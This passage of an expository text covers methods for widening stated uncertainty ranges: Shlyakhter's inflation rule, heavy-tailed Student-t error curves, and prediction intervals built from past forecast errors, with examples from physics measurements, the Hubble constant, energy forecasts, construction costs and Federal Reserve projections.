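The rule assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. Shlyakhter ran into a problem with this assumption in studies of leukaemia among workers exposed to electromagnetic fields. For the study of electricians that found a risk ratio of 3.0, widening with u = 1 extends the 95% range from 1.3–7.0 to about 0.6–16, which includes 1, the ratio for no effect. Large errors across the whole set of studies were also about as common as in physics, which made it easy to dismiss the positive findings as ordinary overconfidence.

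He thought that was premature. Of 15 studies of acute myelogenous leukaemia, 13 found a ratio above 1. If the true ratio were 1 and the studies were independent and unbiased, the chance of 13 or more finding a ratio above 1 would be about 0.4%. Wider ranges can't explain such lopsided results, but a real effect or a tendency to publish positive findings could. Epidemiologists also note that mistakes about who was exposed usually push the ratio towards 1. When they do, a symmetric range extends too far towards 1.

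Because the rule is symmetric, it also assigns probability to outcomes that make little sense. In the sea-level example, it gives a fall of more than 84 cm the same 1.4% chance as a rise of more than 150 cm. Shlyakhter also applied the rule to the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, using the formula 1.2 °C/(1 − f), where f is the combined strength of the feedbacks. Under the normal curve, there was a 1% chance of more than 5 °C. With u = 1, he raised that threshold to more than 10 °C, but his inputs put it above 20 °C. The same inputs give about a 0.6% chance that f is 1 or more, where the formula breaks down and implies runaway warming.

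Shlyakhter recognised the problem and proposed cutting off the tails where outside evidence rules them out. This is easy when there is a sharp physical limit. He and Kammen cite a simple statistical model that gave a 1% chance of finding an atomic nucleus that absorbs neutrons 3,000 times more strongly than expected. The model ignored a known physical constraint that provides a natural cut-off. For cases where the outside evidence is vague, he offered no method, saying only that the uncertainty estimates should reflect it.

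The rule never narrows a range, because t cannot be less than 1. If experts state ranges that are too wide, as the experimenters who measured the ohm did, the rule can at best leave them unchanged. Hammitt and Shlyakhter later suggested allowing values of t below 1, since forecasters are sometimes underconfident. The 1992 version had allowed such values, and it gives a probability of about 5%, as published, for a sea-level rise above one metre. The later version, which excludes them, gives nearly 8%.

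Shlyakhter and Kammen assumed that t follows half of a normal curve because this leads to simple exponential tails, not because the data required it. They conceded that other shapes, such as a lognormal, might fit as well. Two separate exponential curves, one for positive and one for negative errors, fitted the physics data better than one. Shlyakhter kept the single parameter because it made data sets easy to compare and he thought it was enough for choosing a safety factor.

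A default factor also widens the range from a careful study as much as the range from a careless one, although the careful study's author may already have allowed for hidden errors. Shlyakhter considered this a legitimate concern. He wanted analysts to state the factor separately so that readers could undo it, and thought it would often be better for the experts themselves to include a safety factor.

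### Later use and criticism

Shlyakhter and his co-authors produced the main applications of the method and recommended it for any field with a history of forecasts. He and Hammitt used it to study the value of further research, which overconfident analysts can easily underestimate.

One of their examples is a choice between a safe option that pays nothing and a risky one that pays 1 − θ, where θ is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between −s and s. An analyst who believes that s is 1 sees no reason to investigate θ, because the risky option can never pay less than zero. If s is really 3, knowing θ before choosing is worth 0.33 on average, a third of the risky option's expected payoff. In a second example, widening the range makes research look less valuable.

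Hammitt and Shlyakhter also tested the curve on 382 of the energy forecasts. They compared the average squared normalised error, which gives the largest errors the most weight, with the value each curve predicts.

| | Observed | Normal curve | u = 1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 382 forecasts | 668 | 1 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| Without the 67 errors above 10 | 14.9 | 1 | 3.5 | 10.4 |

Even with u = 3, the curve understated the average squared error almost 50-fold. Without the 67 largest errors, it was too low by a factor of only 1.4. But those 67 errors, all beyond ten standard deviations, make up 18% of the forecasts, while the curve puts fewer than 3% that far out. A "95%" range built with the factor of 4.15 would have missed at least 18% of the outcomes in this set. This is a poor result for energy data, since the value of 3 is based partly on energy forecasts. The rule was still a large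 improvement on the normal curve.

A more basic objection is that the rule treats surprise as a matter of probability. The economist George Shackle had developed a theory of potential surprise as an alternative to probability, but Hammitt and Shlyakhter do not discuss his theory. Shackle's approach may suit events that nobody has thought of, but an analyst who needs a 95% range has to use probabilities in some form.

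The most damaging evidence against the curve is that it predicts too many ordinary errors and too few extreme ones. With u = 1, it puts 55% of errors beyond one standard deviation and 0.02% beyond ten, whereas the shares among Bailey's pairs of particle physics measurements were 41% and 0.4%. The comparison is imperfect because Bailey divided each difference by the combined uncertainty of two measurements. Raising u would make extreme errors more common, but it would also increase the excess of ordinary ones. Bailey adds that even the earlier data sets with reportedly exponential tails contain more errors beyond about five standard deviations than an exponential curve allows.

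## Choosing a heavy-tailed curve instead of a wider normal one

An inflation factor stretches the normal curve without changing its shape, so no single factor can match both the moderate and the extreme disagreements between Bailey's paired measurements, but heavy-tailed curves can. The choice of curve matters little for a 95% range, but it largely determines the probability of an event far outside that range.

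### Curves that agree at 95%

In nuclear physics, 5% of Bailey's pairs disagree by more than 4.0 standard deviations. A normal curve widened by a factor of 2.04 matches this figure. An exponential curve, a Student-t curve with ν = 2 and a Cauchy curve (the Student-t with ν = 1) can match it too. The table shows the share of errors that each matched curve puts beyond other distances.

| Standard deviations | Widened normal | Exponential | Student-t, ν = 2 | Cauchy | Observed |
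|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | 33% | 22% | 16% | 10% | 16% |
| More than 3 | 14% | 11% | 8.4% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| More than 5 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| More than 10 | 0.0001% | 0.06% | 0.85% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The widened normal curve puts twice as many disagreements beyond two standard deviations as there were, but only one in a million beyond ten, when the actual share was almost one in a hundred. The Student-t curve is close in every row, even though the matching set only its width.

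The curves separate because they fall at different rates. On the exponential curve, doubling the distance squares the probability, so 5% at four standard deviations becomes 0.25% at eight. The normal curve falls even faster. The tail of a Student-t curve follows a power law, with probability roughly proportional to 1/x^ν at distance x. With ν = 2, each doubling of the distance divides the probability by about four, no matter how far out in the tail the doubling starts.

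In satellite navigation, a receiver calculates a protection level, a bound that its position error should almost never exceed. Errors beyond two or three standard deviations are more common than the normal curve predicts, so engineers usually use a normal curve wide enough to cover them, which makes it too wide in the middle. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a Cauchy curve for the middle and a normal curve for the tails. Compared with older methods, this lowered the vertical protection level by 15% on average for symmetric errors and by 21% to 47% for lopsided ones.

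### How doubt about the standard deviation shapes the tail

Shlyakhter obtained his exponential tail by averaging normal curves of different widths. He assumed that the true standard deviation is t times the stated one, and that t varies from case to case. Different assumptions about how t varies give different tails. An error of 20 stated standard deviations is practically impossible if t is 2 but unremarkable if t is 20, so the far tail depends on how probable very large values of t are.

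| Assumed spread of t | Tail of the errors |
|---|---|
| Never above some maximum | Eventually falls as fast as a normal curve |
| Half of a normal curve | Exponential |
| Lognormal | Slower than exponential, but faster than any power law |
| Density proportional to 1/t^(ν + 1) for large t | Power law, 1/x^ν |

In the last row, if the chance that t exceeds some value falls to a quarter whenever that value doubles, then the chance of an error beyond x also falls to a quarter whenever x doubles.

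Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, discuss two such assumptions. Like Shlyakhter, they treat the stated uncertainty as a lower bound on the true one. A density of 1/t² gives tails as heavy as the Cauchy curve's. A density of 1/t gives still heavier tails, but its total probability is infinite unless t has a maximum.

In one of their simulations, a heavy-tailed curve moved the estimate close to the true value, which widening did not do. The true value was 1, and the data included one stray measurement with a very small stated uncertainty. The standard weighted average was 1.166 ± 0.019. Multiplying the uncertainty by 2.9, to reflect the scatter in the data, gave 1.166 ± 0.054, still three standard deviations from the truth. The 1/t² assumption gave 1.019 ± 0.037, because under a heavy-tailed curve a lone distant value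 is a probable mistake and has little influence. When the simulated data were consistent, however, the same assumption unnecessarily raised the uncertainty from 0.022 to 0.037.

Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, ask why the doubt should stop at one level, since any estimate of an error has an error of its own. In their simplest model, each level multiplies the standard deviation by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Five levels make errors beyond five standard deviations 146 times as common as on the normal curve, and 25 levels make them 5,321 times as common. (Their tables label these figures as the result of 1% steps, but their formula gives them for 10% steps.)

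With many levels, the precision (one divided by the variance) is approximately lognormal. Taleb and Cirillo replace the lognormal with a similar gamma distribution, because the average then has an exact solution, the Student-t. The Student-t exaggerates the far tail of their model, because large errors come from precisions near zero, where the gamma distribution has more probability than the lognormal. They describe the replacement as cautious because the lognormal has the heavier upper tail, but that tail contains high precisions, which produce small errors.

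### The Student-t curve and errors on errors

For an error of x stated standard deviations, the Student-t density is

f(x) = Γ((ν + 1)/2) / (s √(νπ) Γ(ν/2)) · (1 + x²/(νs²))^(−(ν + 1)/2)

The gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, is there only to make the total probability 1. The scale s sets the width of the middle, and ν sets how heavy the tails are.

Cowan (2018), in *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters*, linked ν to something an expert can estimate. Physicists often base a systematic error on fairly arbitrary choices, and Cowan thinks that the result could reasonably be off by 50% or even a factor of two. He assumed that the estimated variance follows a gamma distribution around the true variance. If r is the relative uncertainty in the stated standard deviation, the normalised errors then follow a Student-t curve with s = 1 and

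ν = 1 / (2r²)

An analyst who thinks the stated standard deviation could easily be wrong by half would set r = 0.5, which gives ν = 2.

| r | ν | 95% bound | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 1.96 | 0.00006% | Practically zero |
| 0.22 | About 10 | 2.23 | 0.05% | 0.0002% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.30 | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.71 | 1 | 12.7 | 13% | 6.3% |

A 22% uncertainty in the standard deviation (r = 0.22) makes the 95% range only 14% wider than the normal curve's, but it makes errors beyond five standard deviations more than 900 times as common. When r is large, it only roughly measures the relative uncertainty in the standard deviation, because Cowan defines r as half the relative uncertainty in the variance, and the two are close only when both are small.

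The last row describes an expert who has only two measurements and judges the uncertainty from the gap between them. Suppose an astronomer measures the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, from two galaxies and gets 70 and 71. The average is 70.5, and the astronomer takes half the gap, 0.5, as its uncertainty. But if each measurement really has a standard deviation of 5 and the two were close only by chance, the average has a standard deviation of about 3.5, seven times the stated figure.

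### Bailey's 41,000 measurements

Bailey fitted a separate Student-t curve to the pairs from each field. The medical data came from the Cochrane Collaboration's reviews of trials, and the particle and nuclear data from standard reference tables. In the interlaboratory comparisons, several laboratories measured the same sample or standard without knowing each other's results.

| | Measurements | Quantities | ν | 95% bound | Beyond 10 |
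|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 14,097 | 617 | 1.6 | 9.0 | 4.2% |
| Physical constants | 320 | 7 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 2.9% |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 1,437 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 864 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 0.4% |
| Medical research | 5,580 | 310 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.3% |
| Stable particles only | 3,041 | 335 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.05% |

In the interlaboratory comparisons, 12% of pairs disagreed by more than five standard deviations. In the other fields, the fitted scale s was between about 0.9 and 1.2, so researchers had judged the size of their ordinary errors quite well but had mostly failed to allow for the rare large ones.

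Bailey also tried Lévy curves, a heavy-tailed family that includes the normal and Cauchy curves as special cases. They fit worse than the Student-t curves, with chi-squared statistics 4 to 30 times as large. Lévy curves are a natural candidate because a sum of independent errors that follow a Lévy curve has the same shape.

A few laboratories' results came close to the normal curve. Bailey selected the six national laboratories that had reported the most comparisons, including those of Germany, Japan and the United States. Their measurements of physical standards, such as mass and length, gave a ν of about 10. Skill alone doesn't explain this, because the same laboratories' analyses of chemical samples, such as mercury in salmon, gave a ν of about 2. Bailey attributes the lighter tail to shared methods and regular comparisons, but warns that laboratories with shared methods can also agree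 on a wrong answer.

Why should errors follow a power law at all? Bailey suggests that researchers look for hidden errors by repeating a measurement under different conditions, and that they are more likely to notice large errors than small ones. If the possible errors have a density proportional to 1/t^α before any checking, and the researchers make N independent checks, the errors that survive follow a curve close to a Student-t with

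ν = N − 1 + α

With α = 1, a ν of 3 corresponds to three independent checks. That sounds realistic, since a team can rarely change all its equipment, methods and people between checks. But Bailey inferred the number of checks from the shape of the curve rather than counting them.

His explanation for the exponential tails in earlier studies, that they had left out some of the most discrepant data, is easy to test with a calculation. Take a Student-t curve with ν = 2 and s = 1, and delete every error beyond ten standard deviations, as Shlyakhter did:

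| | More than 2 | More than 4 | More than 6 | More than 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 18% | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| After deleting errors beyond 10 | 18% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

After the deletion, the share shrinks by a factor of about three at every step, so it looks much like a straight line on Shlyakhter's logarithmic plot. The results also fit his physics records, where 15 to 30% of errors exceeded two standard deviations and about 5% exceeded four. His data are therefore compatible with a power law.

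The reverse is also possible, since pooling quantities that each have an exponential tail could produce an apparent power law. Bailey objects that this would require researchers to vary wildly in how well they judge their uncertainties. The objection is weaker for forecasts, because some sectors in Shlyakhter's energy record had errors of more than 100 standard deviations.

### The Hubble constant

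Pooling is unnecessary when a single quantity has been measured hundreds of times. In *Non-Gaussian Error Distribution of Hubble Constant Measurements*, Chen, Gott and Ratra compared 461 published values of the Hubble constant with 71, the value from a satellite survey of the early universe. Only 69% of the published values were within two of their own standard deviations of 71. Under a normal distribution, 95.4% would have been, but the range had to extend seven standard deviations to each side to include that many.

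Chen and colleagues fitted four curves and calculated how often chance alone would produce a fit as poor as the one they saw. (The published values are not fully independent, so these probabilities are rough.)

| Curve | Best scale | Chance of a fit this poor | Predicted 95.4% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.8 | Below 0.1% | 3.6 |
| Cauchy | 1.1 | 9% | 15 |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 1.3 | 80% | 5.9 |
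| Exponential | 1.5 | 96% | 4.6 |

The test rejects the normal curve even after widening, but it can't distinguish the Student-t from the exponential. These two curves differ greatly in the far tail, where the fitted Student-t puts 1.6% of errors beyond ten standard deviations and the exponential puts 0.13%. The test missed this difference because it used 21 groups with equal expected numbers of measurements, so the last group combined everything beyond about five standard deviations. The observed bound of 7.0 favours the Student-t, though both curves fall short of it.

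In 2019 one team reported a Hubble constant of 74.0 ± 1.4 from nearby stars and supernovae, while observations of the early universe gave 67.4 ± 0.5, a gap of 4.4 standard deviations. López-Corredoira (2024), in *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars*, checked how unusual such a gap is. Of 163 values published from 1976 to 2019, 11.7% were more than three standard deviations from the weighted average. An exponential curve fitted the record well, and it gives an error of 4.4 standard deviations or more a probability of about 1 in 28. A normal curve gives the same probability to an error of 2.1 standard deviations or more.

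Wang, López-Corredoira and Wei (2023), in *The Hubble Tension Survey*, repeated the exercise with 216 values from 2012 to 2022 and again found too much scatter. But the values formed two clusters, and when the data were split at 71, each group was compatible with a normal curve. Splitting measurements by their results is bound to reduce the disagreement within each group. Still, two clusters suggest that at least one method has a consistent bias. A heavy-tailed curve with a single peak would then describe the errors poorly, even if it matched their overall size.

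### Other recent tests

*An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results* (Sahin and Özcan, 2026) found ranges that needed no widening. When a search at the Large Hadron Collider finds no new particle, physicists publish a limit on how often the particle could be produced, along with bands that should contain that limit 68.3% and 95.4% of the time if the particle doesn't exist. In 55 papers from 2020 to 2025, the bands from the CMS experiment contained 66.1% and 95.3% of the limits. Those from the ATLAS experiment contained 73.3% and 99.2%, so the wider band was too wide. This might reflect caution, or it might arise because some teams calculate the expected limit after fitting their model to the same data. The test stops at two standard deviations, so it provides no evidence about the far tail.

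Researchers elsewhere in particle physics are also trying heavy-tailed models of systematic error. Canonero and Cowan (2024), in *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations*, applied Cowan's model to the mass of the top quark and added an invented outlier to show how conflicting measurements affect the result. *Parton distribution functions and strong coupling constant* (2026) reports tests with Student-t systematic errors in fits that describe the inside of the proton. Treating the systematic errors as exactly known made the resulting uncertainties too small.

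Errors in machine-learning predictions have heavy tails too. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) reports values of ν from 0.8 to 10 in several data sets. If each stated uncertainty were correct and each error normal, the spread of the stated uncertainties would predict the tail of the errors. It did not in any of these data sets, so either the individual errors were not normal or the stated uncertainties were wrong.

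### Infinite variance

The variance of a Student-t curve is s²ν/(ν − 2) when ν is above 2, and infinite when ν is 2 or less. The records for interlaboratory comparisons and physical constants have ν below 2, and the record for nuclear physics has ν at 2. A standard deviation calculated from such a record doesn't converge as more errors are added, because occasionally a new error is large enough to dominate the total. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) faced the same problem when simulating errors for a data set with ν below 2, and used 2.1 instead.

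Bounds such as the 95% bound are finite for every ν, so an analyst can state those and leave out the standard deviation. An analyst who replaces a normal curve with a Student-t can otherwise narrow the 95% range by accident, by adjusting the scale to keep the stated standard deviation. With ν = 3, this adjustment puts the 95% bound at 1.84 stated standard deviations instead of 1.96, even though the new curve was meant to be more cautious, because so much of its variance comes from the far tail.

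Heavy-tailed errors also combine differently from normal ones. Independent normal errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 have a combined standard deviation of 5. Bailey points out that the widths of Cauchy errors add, so widths of 3 and 4 combine to 7. The average of 100 independent estimates with Cauchy errors is no more accurate than a single estimate.

### Cutting off impossible values

A power law gives some probability to absurd outcomes. A Student-t with ν = 2, applied to Oerlemans's sea-level projection of 33 ± 32 cm, gives a 3.4% chance that the sea will rise more than 150 cm by 2050, close to the 3.0% from Shlyakhter's rule. The same curve also gives about a 1 in 1,800 chance that the sea will rise more than ten metres, and the same chance that it will fall more than nine.

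Suppose glaciologists could rule out a rise of more than two metres. An analyst could delete the probability above that limit and scale up the rest to total 100%. The chance of more than 150 cm would then drop from 3.4% to 1.7%. If the analyst instead moved the probability above the limit to the limit itself, the chance would stay at 3.4%. Deleting is right when the evidence for the limit also shows that the causes of a larger rise do not exist. If a cause of rapid melting remains possible but would run out of ice at two metres, the probability belongs at the limit.

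When the limit is vague, the curve can change gradually to one that falls faster, much as Li and colleagues switched from a Cauchy curve to a normal one. Any cut-off makes the variance finite, but its size depends heavily on where the cut-off is. The standard deviation of a Cauchy curve is about 8 times its scale if the curve is cut at 100 times the scale, and about 25 times if it is cut at 1,000 times.

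Limits also affect the error record. Two measurements of a percentage can't differ by more than 100 points, which limits how extreme the disagreements in a record of percentages can be. Bailey simulated this effect and found it was small. The largest correction, for medical research, would reduce ν by about 0.1.

### How little data bears on the far tail

Shlyakhter's three physics sets contain 340 pairs. Under the curves in this section's first table, that many pairs would include about three errors beyond ten standard deviations if the errors followed a Student-t curve with ν = 2, and most likely none if the tail were exponential. Three errors are very few for choosing between curves that differ 15-fold at that distance, and his cut-off would have removed them anyway. The 79 particle pairs alone would include no such error about half the time, even under the Student-t curve.

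Estimating the chance of a rare event directly from a sample tends to give too low a figure, because most samples contain none of the extreme values that matter. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) measured this in simulations with known answers. When the data came from a Student-t curve with ν = 5, more than three quarters of the estimates were over 70% too low, but with ν = 10, most were within 50% of the truth.

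Fitting a curve helps only if its shape still holds beyond the data. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) warns that even methods designed to allow for unsuspected errors probably misjudge the far tail, for example when several measurements share an undetected error.

### When the shape matters more than the width

Once an analyst has corrected the 95% range, the curve's shape determines how far wider ranges extend beyond it. The table gives the half-widths of these wider ranges as multiples of the corrected 95% half-width.

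| Range | Normal | Exponential | Student-t, ν = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 99% | 1.31 | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| 99.9% | 1.68 | 2.31 | 7.34 |

As a rule of thumb, the inflation factor matters most for 90% and 95% ranges, and the curve's shape matters most for events more than about one and a half times as far from the central estimate as the corrected 95% bound. At that distance, the Student-t curve gives seven times the normal curve's probability. At twice the bound's distance, it gives 1.3%, about 150 times the normal curve's 0.009%. An analyst without a long record could try ν = 2, 3 and 10, roughly the span of Bailey's results, and report how much the answer changes.

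Some problems do not need a heavy tail. A normal curve did well for certain energy forecasts, and when the data agree, the best estimate often depends little on the tails. *Cosmological measurements from the CMB and BAO are insensitive to the tail* (2024) reports that replacing the normal curve with Student-t curves (ν = 104 and ν = 13) barely changed the results.

For AI catastrophe, the rule of thumb depends on how a forecaster arrives at the number. If someone states a probability with a 90% range, the main question is how much to widen it. If a model calculates the probability as the chance that some quantity crosses a distant threshold, the assumed tail could change the answer a hundredfold, and there is no error record for such models to show which tail is right.

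## Replacing the stated range with the distribution of past errors

Inflation factors and heavy-tailed curves both start from the stated range. If stated ranges contain little information about the size of future errors, an analyst can ignore them and use the past errors directly. Williams and Goodman proposed this in 1971 for forecasts from statistical models. An analyst fits the model to the early part of a series, forecasts the values that follow and records the errors, then adds one more observation to the fitted data and repeats the process. According to Gardner (1988), the procedure was so tedious that nobody seemed to have used it since. Computers have removed that obstacle, and the method also works for forecasts based on human judgement, because it needs only the forecasts and the outcomes.

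The errors have to come from real forecasts, not from a model's fit to the data used to build it. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* compared the two kinds of error for 1,001 time series. About as many observations as expected fell outside the theoretical ranges when the models were fitted, but far more did when the models made forecasts.

### A worked example

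Suppose an energy agency forecasts that a country will use 200 terawatt-hours of electricity in five years' time, with a range from 190 to 210. The outcomes of ten of its earlier five-year forecasts are now known. These are the errors, as the percentage by which the outcome was above or below the forecast:

−9, −5, −3, −1, +1, +3, +4, +6, +9, +15

Ten errors divide the number line into 11 gaps, including the open-ended ones at either end. If the new error comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to fall in any gap. The chance that it lies between −9% and +15% is therefore 9/11, which gives an 82% range from 182 to 230. Dropping the most extreme error at each end gives a 64% range from 190 to 218. The agency's own range covers errors of up to 5% either way, and only six of the ten past errors were that small.

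The past forecasts must have the same horizon as the new one, because errors grow with the horizon. For US electricity sales, the standard deviation of the government's forecast errors rises from 1.5% for forecasts one year ahead to 8% for those ten years ahead.

There are several variants of the method:

- **Raw errors.** This is the calculation above. The median error is +2%, so the range implies a central forecast of 204 instead of the agency's 200.
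- **Centred errors.** Subtracting the median from every error keeps the agency's forecast in the middle. The 82% range becomes 178 to 226.
- **A normal curve fitted to the errors.** The standard deviation is 7.0%. A normal curve of that width around 200 gives an 82% range from 181 to 219 and a 95% range from 172 to 228. The raw errors alone can't provide a 95% range, because 82% is the most that ten errors can cover.
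- **A normal curve fitted to past changes.** This ignores the forecasts and uses how much electricity consumption itself has changed over five-year periods. It is useful when few forecasts have been checked.

### Eighteen energy forecasts

In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) compared these four variants on 18 quantities from the *Annual Energy Outlook*, the US government publication that Shlyakhter had also used. The quantities included oil prices, coal production and household energy use. They built the ranges from the record for 1985 to 2002 and tested them on the outlooks from 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009. They graded the results with the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards a forecast for putting its probability close to the outcome.

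| Method | Quantities on which it did best |
|---|---|
| Normal curve fitted to past errors | 9 |
| Centred errors | 4 |
| Normal curve fitted to past changes | 3 |
| Raw errors | 2 |

The normal curve fitted to past errors also beat the outlooks' published scenarios on all 18 quantities. On average, only 14% of outcomes fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. Because the scenarios have no probabilities attached, Kaack and colleagues also interpreted them generously, as a normal curve with the farthest scenario one standard deviation from the forecast. The best method for each quantity still clearly beat this curve on 17 of the 18.

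The ranking of the four methods is much less certain. On 11 quantities, the best method scored less than 3% better than the second best, and adding one year of data changed which method came first for some of them. There were at most 11 test cases at each horizon and only five at nine years. The significance tests also treated those cases as independent, although successive outlooks often contain the same error.

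Even so, Shlyakhter's method had not been tested this way before. Kaack and colleagues remark that the 1994 paper by Shlyakhter's group on the same agency's projections did not test how often actual values fell within its intervals. The group had fitted a curve to past errors but had not tried it on later forecasts.

This method can produce very wide ranges. For oil price forecasts made ten years ahead, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.965 on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of $100 a barrel has a 95% range of about $15 to $660. This range is little help in planning an oil field, but it describes how well the agency has forecast oil prices.

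### What the normal curve's success says about heavy tails

These results seem to contradict the evidence for heavy tails. A normal curve did best here, but Shlyakhter's energy record, from the same publication, had many errors beyond 100 standard deviations.

Much of the difference comes from what each group divided the errors by. Shlyakhter divided by the stated range, so many of the very large values probably reflect tiny ranges. Kaack's group used percentage errors and gave each quantity and forecast horizon its own standard deviation, calculated from those errors. Separating the quantities removes some of the mixing of different widths that produces heavy tails in Shlyakhter's derivation. Kaack's group also took logarithms of prices, which makes large upward errors in dollars much less surprising.

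A normal curve also has an advantage over raw errors in small samples, because its tails extend beyond the largest past error, where the raw distribution stops. *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) compared the two in simulations with about 90 past errors. Even under ideal conditions, 80% ranges from raw errors were slightly too narrow, covering 78% of outcomes against 79% for a fitted normal curve. When the true errors were strongly lopsided, the raw errors still covered 78%, but the normal curve covered 87%, because occasional large errors inflated its standard deviation and made the 80% range too wide.

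The energy test provides almost no evidence about extreme errors. If a normal curve and a Student-t curve with ν = 2 have the same 95% range, then in 11 test cases the expected number of errors more than 1.5 times as far out as the 95% bound is 0.04 under the normal curve and 0.25 under the Student-t. Most likely there will be none under either curve. The normal curve's success is good evidence for using it for 80% or 90% ranges of energy quantities, but no reason to trust it for a one-in-a-thousand event.

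A more recent thesis seems to favour raw errors. Agovic (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, applied the same four methods to 17 quantities from the US government's monthly short-term outlook. Over horizons of up to two years, raw errors scored best or tied for best on 16 of them. This result is plausible because energy prices are prone to sudden upward spikes, which a symmetric curve describes badly. But the thesis describes no separate test period. If Agovic used the same errors to build the ranges and to score them, raw errors had an unfair advantage, because no other distribution can score better on a set of errors than the distribution of that set.

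### When to correct for past bias

Using raw past errors also corrects for bias, by shifting the forecast by the median past error. In Kaack's test, this shift made the forecast less accurate for 16 of the 18 quantities; the exceptions were coal production and household energy use. The agency had overestimated coal prices for many years and then underestimated them for many years, so a correction based on the first period would have lowered later forecasts that were already too low.

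Agovic found a similar reversal in forecasts of US oil production. Year-ahead forecasts were on average 8.7% too high until July 2008 and 3.1% too low after that, as the shale boom began. Over the whole period the two biases largely cancelled, so the forecasts looked nearly unbiased.

Correcting a bias works well if the bias is constant. Lee and Scholtes simulated a forecaster who was always too high by one standard deviation of the random variation. The usual theoretical 80% range contained only 59% of outcomes one step ahead, but a range built from past errors, including their average, contained 79%.

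Cost estimates for large construction projects are a real example of lasting bias. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on megaprojects, and two colleagues studied 258 transport projects in 2002. Nine out of ten had cost more than planned, and overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, which uses the distribution of overruns in similar past projects to set a percentage, called an uplift, that is added to the new estimate. The planner chooses the uplift based on how much risk of a further overrun is acceptable.

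In 2004 he and the consultancy COWI calculated uplifts for the UK Department for Transport from 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels:

| Acceptable chance of an overrun | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 23% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% | 55% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% | 83% |

The first row corrects only the bias, and the others add a margin for uncertainty. An early application was a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of £255 million. Its promoters had added £64 million to allow for contingencies and optimism, for a total of £319 million. The rail uplifts gave a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. The city built only part of the line, within a larger scheme that went far over its own budget, so the outcome is not a clean test of these figures.

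The bottom row of the table depends on very few projects. The 83% for bridges and tunnels is determined by only the three or four largest overruns among 34 projects. An uplift could also encourage overspending if managers treat the larger budget as money they are free to use.

UK Treasury guidance takes a similar approach, raising cost estimates by percentages drawn from a review of 50 large public projects. The uplift to capital cost is up to 44% for standard civil engineering and up to 66% for unusual projects. Planners start from the upper figure and may reduce it if they can show that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. This rewards good management, but it also allows the optimism that the uplift was meant to correct to affect the estimate again.

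The difference between energy and construction suggests that an analyst should correct for bias if it has had the same sign over several separate periods and its cause is still present. Otherwise it is safer to center the range on the forecast and use past errors only to set its width. In construction, promoters who want their projects approved still have a reason to underestimate costs, whereas nothing comparable kept the energy errors in one direction.

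### Central-bank error ranges

The US Federal Reserve (2024) publishes its policymakers' projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates, and draws a 70% range around each median projection based on past forecast errors. The range extends above and below the median by the root mean squared error of private and government forecasts over roughly the previous 20 years, calculated separately for each forecast horizon. If errors are normally distributed around zero, this range covers 68% of outcomes.

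For growth in the following year, the 70% range implied by past errors has extended around two percentage points either side of the projection. In the Federal Reserve's June *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), the median projection for growth in 2026 was 1.6%. Without the three highest and three lowest, the projections ran from 1.5% to 1.8%, while the range implied by past errors ran from roughly −0.4% to 3.6%. Close agreement among forecasters was therefore a poor guide to how wrong they might all be.

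A rough check for the five years from 2019 compares the median projection from the preceding December with the growth figures that the Federal Reserve later reported.

| Year | Projected growth | Actual growth | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.3% | 3.2% | +0.9 |
| 2020 | 2.0% | −1.1% | −3.1 |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 5.4% | +1.2 |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 0.7% | −3.3 |
| 2023 | 0.5% | 3.1% | +2.6 |

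A range of two points either way would have missed three of the five outcomes, when a 70% range should miss one or two. Luck alone would produce three or more misses about 16% of the time, so this doesn't discredit the ranges. But it does show their main weakness, that a crisis widens them only after it has happened. The record used for the 2020 forecast, for example, didn't include the pandemic.

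Central banks and governments often have few past errors for a given horizon, because they forecast the same calendar year repeatedly as it approaches. In *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, Krüger and Plett (2024) had 1,307 forecasts of German growth but 525 different horizons, or about 2.5 errors for each. They pooled errors from neighbouring horizons and assumed that uncertainty never shrinks as the horizon lengthens. For a forecast made in mid-September, the resulting 80% range is about 0.35 percentage points either way for the current year and 2 points for the next. On US data, their ranges clearly outperformed those from a survey of professional economists. Even with pooling, however, the German errors come from only about 32 calendar years.

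### Conformal prediction

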